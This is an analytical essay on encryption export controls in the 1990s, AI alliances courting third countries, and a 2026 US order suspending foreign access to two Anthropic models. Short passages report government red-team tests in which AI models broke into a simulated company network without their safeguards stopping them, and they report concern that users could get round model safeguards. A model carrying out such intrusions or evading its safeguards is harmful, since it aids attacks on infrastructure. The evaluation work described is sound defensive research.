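Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, set out to measure the foreign industry. The researchers, from George Washington University and the American security company Network Associates, updated a database begun in 1993. They searched the web and trade magazines and asked for information on mailing lists. By May 1999 they had found:

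- 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997
- at least 167 products that used strong methods, with keys that could be longer than 56 bits
- 512 companies in at least 67 countries that made or distributed foreign products.

Outside the United States, Britain made the most encryption products (139), followed by Germany (104), Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel. These eight countries, all American allies, partners or neutral states, made nearly three-quarters of the foreign total. Most of the competition therefore came from countries that the United States had expected to share its concerns.

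The researchers also judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average. Some foreign companies advertised that buying American meant red tape and possibly weak encryption. Customers also heard from competitors, and sometimes from their own governments, that every American product had a back door for the US government.

The survey has limits as evidence against the controls. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that wanted looser rules, paid for part of it. It counted products but not sales, and only about a fifth of them were strong by its own definition. Some of the growth came from better searching, since five of Mexico's six products belonged to one company that the researchers had newly discovered. The internet was also creating demand for encryption everywhere, and the researchers said they lacked the economic data to explain the growth. In 1996 the Commerce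 Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets.

### The Wassenaar dispute

The American government asked other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt similar limits. The Arrangement is a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civil and military uses. It had replaced COCOM, the Western committee that ran such controls during the Cold War, and included former members of the Soviet bloc. Its members agree on a common list, but each decides how to apply it. Until 1998 the list exempted mass-market software, whatever its key length.

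In Vienna on 2 and 3 December 1998, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits and most other encryption products with keys longer than 56 bits. The US and German governments gave opposite accounts of the result. Pressman's Reuters report, *U.S. gets its way on crypto controls*, quotes the American envoy, David Aaron, as saying, "They plugged a loophole." The German economics ministry announced that the members had relaxed the controls and prevented new restrictions.

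The two governments had also disagreed about key recovery, which lets someone other than the user, such as the police with a court order, obtain the key. The ministry said that "certain states" had tried and failed to get special treatment for key recovery products. *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (Kuner, 1998) translates the announcement and identifies those states as the United States.

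Each account was partly right. Mass-market software, previously unrestricted, now faced a 64-bit limit, which covered the 128-bit products that many customers wanted. But products with keys of 56 bits or less were now free of controls, and the 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless the members renewed it. The rules for public domain software did not change, so OpenBSD could carry on as before. The IAB and IESG, two bodies that oversee internet standards, deplored the new limit in *Harmful changes to Wassenaar Arrangement* (1998). They warned that it would particularly hurt smaller countries, which might lack the local market or expertise to make up for lost imports.

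European governments had disagreed about encryption until then. Denmark had no controls, while France restricted even domestic use. Diffie and Landau argue that a spying scandal united the governments. A report for the European Parliament in April 1999 described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications, including satellite traffic. Many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying to help its companies, which the American government denied. As with satellite navigation, doubts about an ally gave European governments a reason to want their own protection. In June 2000 the European Union's governments announced an end to encryption export controls among themselves and with close partners, including Japan and the United States.

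### How the United States loosened its rules

The US government relaxed its encryption export rules in stages. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* and the Bureau of Export Administration's reports. The relaxed rules never applied to countries under US embargo.

| Date | What American companies could export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits |
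| Late 1996 | 56-bit products for two years, if the maker promised to develop key recovery, and products of any key length that already had it |
| 1998 | 56-bit products without key recovery, and stronger products for banks, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries |
| January 2000 | Products of any key length to non-government users, after one technical review |
| October 2000 | Nearly all products to any user in the European Union and eight other countries, as soon as the exporter had filed for review |

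Foreign competition was only one of the reasons the US loosened its export rules in January 2000. A bill to loosen them had passed five House committees when Vice President Gore announced the changes. Daniel Bernstein, who sued as a graduate student at Berkeley, had won court rulings that treated publishing encryption code as free speech. The American military also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with strong encryption built in, which companies had little reason to make if they could not export it.

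Third countries' influence is clearest in the last step. American officials had maintained that foreign governments would not drive US policy, but by June 2000 the official in charge of the controls was saying the United States would loosen its rules again if the European Union did, according to WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*. The government's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) explains the October rule as a way to keep Europe's new "free-trade zone" from putting American exporters at a disadvantage.

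### What the controls delayed

In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, Wolfe called the controls futile because strong products were easy to get overseas. Diffie and Landau wanted looser rules too, but they found the controls "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption, including inside the United States, where no law restricted it. American computer companies typically made more than half of their sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive and showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker, so companies had a reason to sell weak encryption everywhere. Froomkin, in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, also concluded that export control probably slowed the spread of encryption at home.

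Customers outside North America could get only low- and medium-grade versions of Netscape's browser until the January 2000 rules, nearly eight years after the 40-bit deal. The company then offered 128-bit encryption in 23 languages (InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*). Anyone who looked for strong encryption could have found it earlier, but most people use the encryption that comes with their software.

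The delay was valuable to the NSA. Diffie and Landau explain that an interception system must select messages to record within a fraction of a second. An encrypted message stands out when few people use encryption, but widespread encryption overwhelms the system even if it is weak. The controls therefore kept most of the world's traffic easy to search, although they could not stop a careful adversary from downloading OpenBSD. Since the officials' aim was delay, the controls worked fairly well by that standard until the late 1990s.

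The Bureau of Export Administration also judged that the controls had achieved their purpose, but it was assessing its own programme. In fiscal year 1999 the government approved 1,517 licence applications and denied 20. This could mean the rules stopped very little, or that companies did not apply when they expected a refusal.

Foreign competition made restraint less attractive to the United States, because each sale lost to a company like Brokat cost American industry money without keeping encryption from the buyer. In the race models, a weaker incentive for restraint means more danger for everyone. But strong encryption also protected banks, companies and private users from criminals and spies, and a National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. If the committee was right, moving work abroad weakened a restriction that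 was doing more harm than good.

### Why the work could move, and how AI differs

The US export rules failed because the work could be done in countries with looser rules. Writing encryption software needed only skilled people and published mathematics, and copying it cost almost nothing. Most of the programmers already lived in Canada, Germany or Israel, so unlike the developers in the earlier relocation example, they did not have to move. One country with permissive rules could supply the whole world, including the United States, which did not restrict imports.

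The rule worked better for software that people could not easily change. Foreign programmers could add encryption to an open-source operating system, whose code anyone may read and alter, much more easily than to a commercial one. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* acknowledges that controls are easier to enforce on proprietary encryption than on open-source encryption.

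Training a frontier AI model takes large numbers of advanced chips as well as skilled people. Few companies can make these chips, and they are in short supply. A government that controls the supply can therefore limit where such training happens, and volunteers cannot get round the limit by writing code in another country.

Releasing an open-weight model is much like releasing encryption software, because anyone can copy the file once it is published, and an American export licence cannot recall it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and scheduled the release of its weights for later that month. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government institutes tested it on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and its safeguards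 did not stop it from trying.

The comparison with encryption is inexact because OpenBSD ran on ordinary computers, while Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, far more than a personal computer's memory can hold. Chip controls can therefore still limit how many copies people run, even after the weights are public.

A delay like the one in the 1990s would also protect less against the misuse of AI. The encryption controls worked on people who used whatever came with their computer, whereas an attacker can seek out the most capable model available. On the simulated network, the strongest closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, succeeded six or seven times in ten. An attacker denied access to those models could still use the best open-weight model, and Woodward and Rogoyski find that the gap between the two is narrowing.

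## Countries that deal with both sides: the Gulf states, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and South Korea

In the 1990s, programmers in Canada and Germany could write their own encryption instead of using American products. Few countries today can make their own advanced AI chips, but many can choose between American and Chinese AI systems, and some have minerals, cheap electricity or money that both the United States and China want. The two powers competed for these countries in 2025 and 2026. If two-player models of the AI race can safely leave these countries out, each should have either sided with one power or made no difference to either.

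### The American chip rule of January 2025

Washington began by rationing chips. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Tier 1.** Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Britain, Taiwan and South Korea, could buy advanced AI chips almost without limit.
- **Tier 2.** Most of the world, including India, the Gulf states, Indonesia and most members of the European Union, needed licences for large orders. Each country had a ceiling of roughly 50,000 advanced chips.
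- **Tier 3.** China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none.

According to the White House's summary of the rule, a Tier 2 government could double its limit on chip purchases by aligning its export controls and technology security with American ones. A company that met American security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. The rule offered third countries more chips in return for security, mainly against smuggling and theft by China.

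Governments in the second tier objected at once. The European Commission said it was concerned that the rule restricted some of its member states and not others, and Poland protested against its second-tier status. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that the limits would push such countries towards Chinese suppliers. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It said, among other reasons, that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to the second tier.

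These countries had no frontier developers, yet their resentment was one of the official reasons for dropping a rule central to American race policy. They also had powerful allies in the United States, including Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, which wanted to sell to them. The new administration disliked the rule anyway. Third countries probably helped end it but could not have done so alone.

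### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Seven months later, on 12 December 2025, the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed a declaration founding Pax Silica, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Its members cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. India joined during its AI summit in early 2026. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Pax Silica a reversal of the Diffusion Rule, because it offers India access where the rule had required licences.

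In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to every layer of AI technology. They also intend to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, coordinate against dumping and protect sensitive technology. The European Union signed on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and the group then had 24 members (*PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, 2026). Thirty-five countries endorsed a separate American statement on the opportunities of AI.

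The framework is non-binding, and ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible outcomes so far, though it names two notable projects, a training programme with Stanford University and a pilot in Panama to modernise ports and customs. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of that money the government had spent.

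China's grouping is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. They included Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Vietnam, Iran, Georgia, Tanzania and others signed at the end of the month, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Membership soon reached 38.

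China's offer is mainly to developing countries. In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, Sun and Zhou (2026) write that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization will help members build their AI capacity through training and joint research, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the United Nations' role in governing the technology. They add that membership does not affect cooperation with third parties and will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development.

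This organization is also mostly a plan. In November 2026, China became the first of the 38 founders to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). More than a hundred states belong to neither this organization nor Pax Silica, even if every member of the European Union is counted as part of Pax Silica.

### Washington tells countries to choose

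Beijing's position allows countries to belong to both groups, while Washington tells them to choose one. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that Beijing argued in a July 2026 paper for the United Nations that every state has the right to choose its own path in digital technology.

In August, Reuters obtained an undated State Department draft letter to the 35 countries that had endorsed the American statement. According to the draft, signing the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment incompatible with membership in conflicting initiatives: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." In its story, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, Reuters described the aim as starving China of resources in the race for the most sophisticated AI.

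In October the department made the same point publicly, telling the Associated Press that a country could not be a trusted member of Pax Silica if it also took a serious part in projects built on a rival vision of superintelligence (Fortune, *Everyone is hedging*, 2026). Its wording, "substantively engaging", leaves room for a country to sign the Chinese agreement and do little else.

On 15 November, ten governments signed a further Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both groups, did not sign. This is weak evidence that it was penalised for its dual membership, because the European Union and most other members did not sign either. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state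 newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the ten "an exclusive small circle".

### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates sided with the United States on AI before anyone had demanded it in writing. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, had bought Chinese equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. Within months G42 had sold its Chinese stakes. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under security assurances that the two companies had worked out with their governments.

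In May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as their own and to align their security rules with American ones to keep chips from reaching China. That November the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

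This is close to what Schweller called bandwagoning for profit. The Emirates gave up one supplier and got chips, investment and a place in the American supply chain in return. It also resembles the Vassal's Wager, except that the Emirates received much of the benefit without having to wait for an American victory.

In mid-2026 the United States also relaxed its limits on AI chips for the Emirates after they supported it in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Washington thus rewarded military support, which is unrelated to how carefully anyone develops AI.

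Saudi Arabia also relies on American hardware but is less exclusive about software. Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, has a deal with Nvidia to expand its computing power. In September 2026, Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, according to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).

Washington can refuse the next shipment of chips, but neither Washington nor Beijing can take back a model whose weights Humain has already downloaded. Companies outside the United States had an obvious reason to want such a model after American models became unavailable to foreign users in June 2026. The Chinese model gives Humain a fallback at low cost, but Humain still depends on American chips to run it at scale and on a Chinese developer to release the next version.

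A two-player model treats AI as a single product that comes from one leader or the other. Saudi Arabia shows that a customer can get different layers, such as chips and AI models, from different sides. American export controls can restrict chips but not published AI models, so Washington would have to attach conditions to the chips to influence which models run on them.

### Kazakhstan and Indonesia

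Kazakhstan went further than Saudi Arabia and joined both groupings. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later signed the founding agreement of the Chinese organization in Shanghai. In August, Reuters knew of no other country that had joined both, and wrote that Kazakhstan's dual membership had alarmed Washington.

Kazakhstan can offer both sides large reserves of the minerals that AI hardware needs, and cheap electricity for data centres. Its government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to 10 billion dollars, to build a "data centre valley". Chinese direct investment reached a record 2.8 billion dollars in 2025, according to local officials. "Everyone is hedging," Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press, but she described Kazakhstan's position as "very precarious".

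The American-backed project is larger on paper, but "up to 10 billion dollars" is a ceiling on future investment, while the Chinese money has already arrived. If Washington enforced its warning, Kazakhstan might lose access to chips for a data centre whose electricity supply and buildings it has already begun to plan. If it left the Chinese organization, it could damage relations with China, a neighbour and major investor.

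Indonesia has so far joined only the Chinese body, but does not consider this a choice against Washington. Its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, signed the agreement in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Indonesia has nickel and copper, which AI and other industries need. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said Indonesia should be able to join both groups "and choose the best system".

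Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told the Associated Press that Beijing needs to court third countries more than Washington does because Washington already has a strong network of allies, and that this gives power to what he calls "swing countries". The evidence supports him on Beijing's softer tone. It is less clear how much power the swing countries have gained, since neither Kazakhstan nor Indonesia has made public any change to American or Chinese AI policy made on its account.

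Both countries act more like the hedgers in Kuik's study of Southeast Asia than like the vassals in the Vassal's Wager. But hedging depends on both leaders tolerating it. The model of Broner and colleagues suggests that a country can align with two dominant powers while their policies are compatible, but must choose when those policies diverge. Washington is using its warnings to try to make membership of the two groups incompatible before the groups have many conflicting rules.

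### South Korea's exemptions

South Korea is an American ally and a founder of Pax Silica, so a two-player model would place it on the American side. But its chip industry gives it a reason to avoid a complete break with China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) reports that Korea makes more than 60 per cent of the world's memory chips and a projected 19 per cent of all chips, and that it sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, so Korean companies and the two leading countries depend on each other.

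The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big Korean memory chip makers, have factories in China that rely on American equipment. The Korean government negotiated exemptions that let the companies bring in this equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. Tran compares the exemptions to financial options, because they gave the companies time to decide where to invest before committing.

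The arrangement depended on American goodwill. In mid-2025 the Trump administration threatened to revoke the exemptions, and in August it announced that they would end on 31 December. At the end of the year it gave the two companies annual approvals for 2026 instead. Korea kept its factories supplied, but it now had to negotiate approvals every year.

Korea received Tier 1 status under the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and the United States withdrew the whole rule in May, before the threats of mid-2025. These dates do not support Tran's account, which presents the status as partial protection and discusses it as part of the response to those threats. The episode is better evidence that American rules give even a top-tier ally only temporary security. Korea's other response was to prepare a fallback, with a national fund of 100 trillion won and support for Korean companies to develop models.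 If one of those companies reached the frontier, Korea would change from a supplier into another competitor in the race.

### Tran's three strategies

Tran calls countries such as South Korea "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with real technical capacity and enough flexibility to deal with both leaders. The paper identifies three strategies and illustrates each with a country:

| Strategy | Country | How it works | Tran's main evidence |
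|---|---|---|---|
| Delay and hedging | South Korea | Put off a final choice and bargain for exceptions | Exemptions for Korean chip factories in China |
| Selective alignment | Singapore | Cooperate with each power on particular tasks, and write rules that work with several systems | A voluntary framework for governing AI, published in 2019 and updated since |
| Normative intermediation | India | Change how other countries describe the problem, and translate between their positions | The shift towards development and inclusion at the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi |

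The argument rests on what Tran calls opacity. Even developers cannot fully explain how large AI models reach their outputs, and governments cannot easily check each other's claims about them. Governments therefore have to rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules. A country that both leading countries trust could run these procedures and gain influence that its own AI industry would never give it.

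This could matter for safety, because in the customer example buyers reward caution only if they have a reliable test to distinguish careful suppliers from reckless ones. Singapore might provide such a test. But Tran's evidence is about frameworks, summits and diplomatic language. None of the three cases includes an American or Chinese developer that delayed or changed a frontier model because a swing state had audited it.

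Tran acknowledges that the study is an initial look at three selected countries, and does not claim that their governments planned these strategies or that a central position in a network leads directly to influence. The Korean case is the strongest, because Korea asked for specific exceptions and got them. But those exceptions protected Korean factories and slightly weakened American controls on China. Other countries can therefore influence the leaders without improving safety.

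### Security conditions without safety tests

The two groups' published documents are mostly about access and security. In the Pax Silica Declaration, members call trustworthy AI systems essential but do not mention testing models, preventing accidents or keeping AI under human control. The San Francisco declaration proposed five working groups, including ones on the adoption of advanced AI and on technology security, but none on model testing.

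American officials have also presented Pax Silica as a way of spreading AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, said in June 2026 that it was important for people to appreciate that "there's no ceiling to technology". The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization does include an aim to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but Beijing has also assured members that they will face no unnecessary constraints, and the organization has not yet begun regular work.

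There is good evidence that efforts to court third countries have loosened the terms on which those countries get hardware. The United States withdrew its caps on chip exports, relaxed its limits for the Emirates and extended Korea's access for a shorter term. These decisions concerned where chips could go, and none lowered a safety standard for a model. The security conditions on Gulf data centres also improve safety, because anyone who stole a frontier model would have its dangerous capabilities without the developer's safeguards.

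It is harder to establish whether competition for these countries leads to faster releases. Xi Jinping promoted Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to American influence when he launched the Shanghai organization, and Sun and Zhou list a shared open-source ecosystem among its aims. Chinese developers therefore have a diplomatic reason to publish models as well as a commercial one. However, Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limiting overseas access to some of its leading models for national security reasons. None of this coverage identifies a model that either side released early to win over a particular country.

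The effect of this courting on the leaders' incentives has to be inferred. The Emirates chose a supplier largely for reasons other than safety, so their business probably gives American developers no new reason to be careful. Indonesia's wish to "choose the best system" might have a worse effect, because if "best" means most capable, its business increases the reward for being ahead. The effect would reverse if Indonesian buyers counted safety as part of "best", but Pangestu did not say that they would.

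Washington's attempt to isolate China could raise or lower safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all capabilities are public, the leading team builds its AI at a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.8, so safety is 0.375. If denying China minerals and customers raises the lead to 0.4 without affecting enmity, safety rises to 0.5. If it also raises enmity to 1, safety rises only to 0.4. If the lead grows only to 0.35 while enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.35. In this model, forcing countries to choose sides therefore improves safety only if it increases the lead by proportionally more than it raises enmity.

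Third countries can also change how fast the leaders build. Data centres have become politically controversial in the United States, and Kazakhstan's cheap electricity or the Gulf's money could let American companies expand anyway. This would weaken one of the few practical limits on the race, though some of the extra computing power would serve customers rather than train new models.

Citizens of host countries may resist. On the weekend of the San Francisco signing, tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*). In the race models, a country's choice of patron is final, but such opposition may stop a government from keeping its promise to host data centres.

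Singapore would be a good test case for whether a swing state can turn its position into pressure for safety. It helped found Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco declaration and says it is considering joining the Chinese organization. It also has more experience than most countries in writing rules for AI. If Washington enforces its demand for exclusivity, Singapore will have to stay out of the Chinese body or risk its place in the American one. Either choice would make it harder for Singapore to run a test that both the United States and China trust. A buyer that cannot switch suppliers also has little leverage when it asks for a safer product.

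## The June 2026 withdrawal of American models from foreign users

In June 2026 the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and for almost three weeks most customers could not use them. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and is meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding security flaws in important software.

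Allied governments had only just joined that programme. Fortune (2026) reported that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had access to Mythos. The order came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced this (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

### From the letter of 12 June to the return of access

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic its order on Friday 12 June, three days after the models' release. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. The government was concerned that users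 could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends the letter and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request |
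| 30 June | The department withdraws its controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to the public after the government approves |

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and contained no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The exemptions of 26 June did little for allies. They covered Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, but Anthropic described these organisations as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working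 with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The limits on GPT-5.6 were less formal. OpenAI agreed to release the model first to partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 of them. OpenAI said that it did not want this arrangement to become "the long-term default". According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI released the model publicly two weeks later, after the administration approved the release.

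### A new use of export law

The letter cited two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither had an obvious connection to a customer in Canada or France. The Harvard Law Review calls it odd that the department restricted all foreign nationals under a rule about a defined set of countries, and notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

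The order also departed from the department's earlier practice. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

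Foreign customers therefore could not have predicted the withdrawal by reading the rules. The Diffusion Rule of 2025 had at least specified which tier each country was in.

### Why a two-player model would approve

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick attributed the order to fears that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. In a two-player race model, this step is sensible because it denies the rival the leader's best system and costs the leader nothing, since the race model includes no other customers. It may also slow the rival's developers, who can train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all capabilities are public, a longer lead lets the leader build its AI more safely.

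Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who oppose the order, concede in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that if the safeguards failed, a model this good at cyberattacks could give a hostile state real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure.

But the order treated allies and rivals alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the letter made no exception for Britain. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Some had already built the models into their daily work, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, a discussion with the analyst Chris McGuire, points out that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still allowed the chips used to make such models to reach China.

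A two-player model also treats the United States as a single actor, although its AI companies depend on foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born, but they overstate the order's effect when they conclude that it locked out most of the companies' own engineers. The legal definition of a foreign person excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other. Still, a company that needs to repair its safeguards quickly is worse off if even a minority of its engineers cannot use the model.

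### How other governments responded

Europe responded quickly, mostly with words. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported talk of a "wake-up call" on 13 June. Three days later, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology warned of an American "kill switch" and called for a response, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026). Stanciuc's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (2026) reported that European control over AI became the main concern at that week's G7 summit in Évian and at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris.

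President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. In a speech at VivaTech, he urged Europeans to support open-source software and prefer European technology (Lellouche, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*, 2026). On 3 December, Euronews reported that he was still pressing Europe to invest faster in AI (*Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment*, 2026).

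Governments also asked for better access to American models. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026), the G7 leaders at Évian discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement to get around the American block. On 25 June, with Fable 5 still unavailable, the European Union signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which offers trusted partners access to AI technology. The Commission had presumably prepared to sign before the order, but it didn't pull out afterwards. Europe was hedging, as it had with Galileo, by moving closer to its supplier while talking about a replacement.

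It is hard to say how much money governments have committed in response to the June order, because some national programmes were already under way. South Korea's plan for a 100 trillion won fund, for instance, dates from 2025. No government seems to have published a budget that it attributed specifically to the order.

### Open-weight models and the missing data

Developers of open-weight models used the withdrawal in their marketing. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available without borders. The next day the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its model Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

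Graylin and Rosenwasser list these releases and say that none of this was coincidence. But nobody trains a large model in a day or two, so Z.ai and Rio must have started well before 12 June. The order probably affected the advertising and perhaps the release dates. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, both built on Qwen. These are good evidence that governments with American partners will use Chinese models, but both projects chose Qwen in 2025, before the order.

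No published figures appear to compare usage or government purchases before and after the order. The closest data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of the traffic among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, since Graylin and Rosenwasser cited the figure on 1 July. OpenRouter's customers can also change models easily, unlike a ministry with a long contract. CEPA, a research organisation in Washington, claims that European and Asian customers are now looking to less erratic suppliers, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the available data.

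### Did the order help China?

The Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American research organisation, argued in July 2026 that ad hoc American controls on AI models could help China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite its article, *Fable of the Mythos Saga*. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, foreign governments and businesses learn from each sudden withdrawal that relying on American AI is risky, and the easiest alternatives to obtain are Chinese and open-weight. On this view, the United States could lose customers because of the order without taking much from China.

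China's gain may be limited because its models carry a similar risk. Woodward and Rogoyski, again citing the Peterson article, warn that countries using Chinese models as insurance are exposed if Beijing changes its mind about sharing them, for example after someone uses one to attack Chinese interests. In August, Beijing was considering limits on overseas access, which would be a step toward such a change.

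The main reply to the Peterson Institute is that the restriction was a safety measure. If a model could help an attacker break into banks or power grids, losing some customers for a few weeks might be justified to fix the problem. In that time, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique behind the government's concern in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocks more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the safeguards and found them extremely strong.

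Anthropic disputes that there was much danger. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results that had worried the government. If that is right, taking Fable 5 offline did little to hinder attackers and considerably hurt organisations that used it to defend their systems. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but outsiders with access to the other models can check it.

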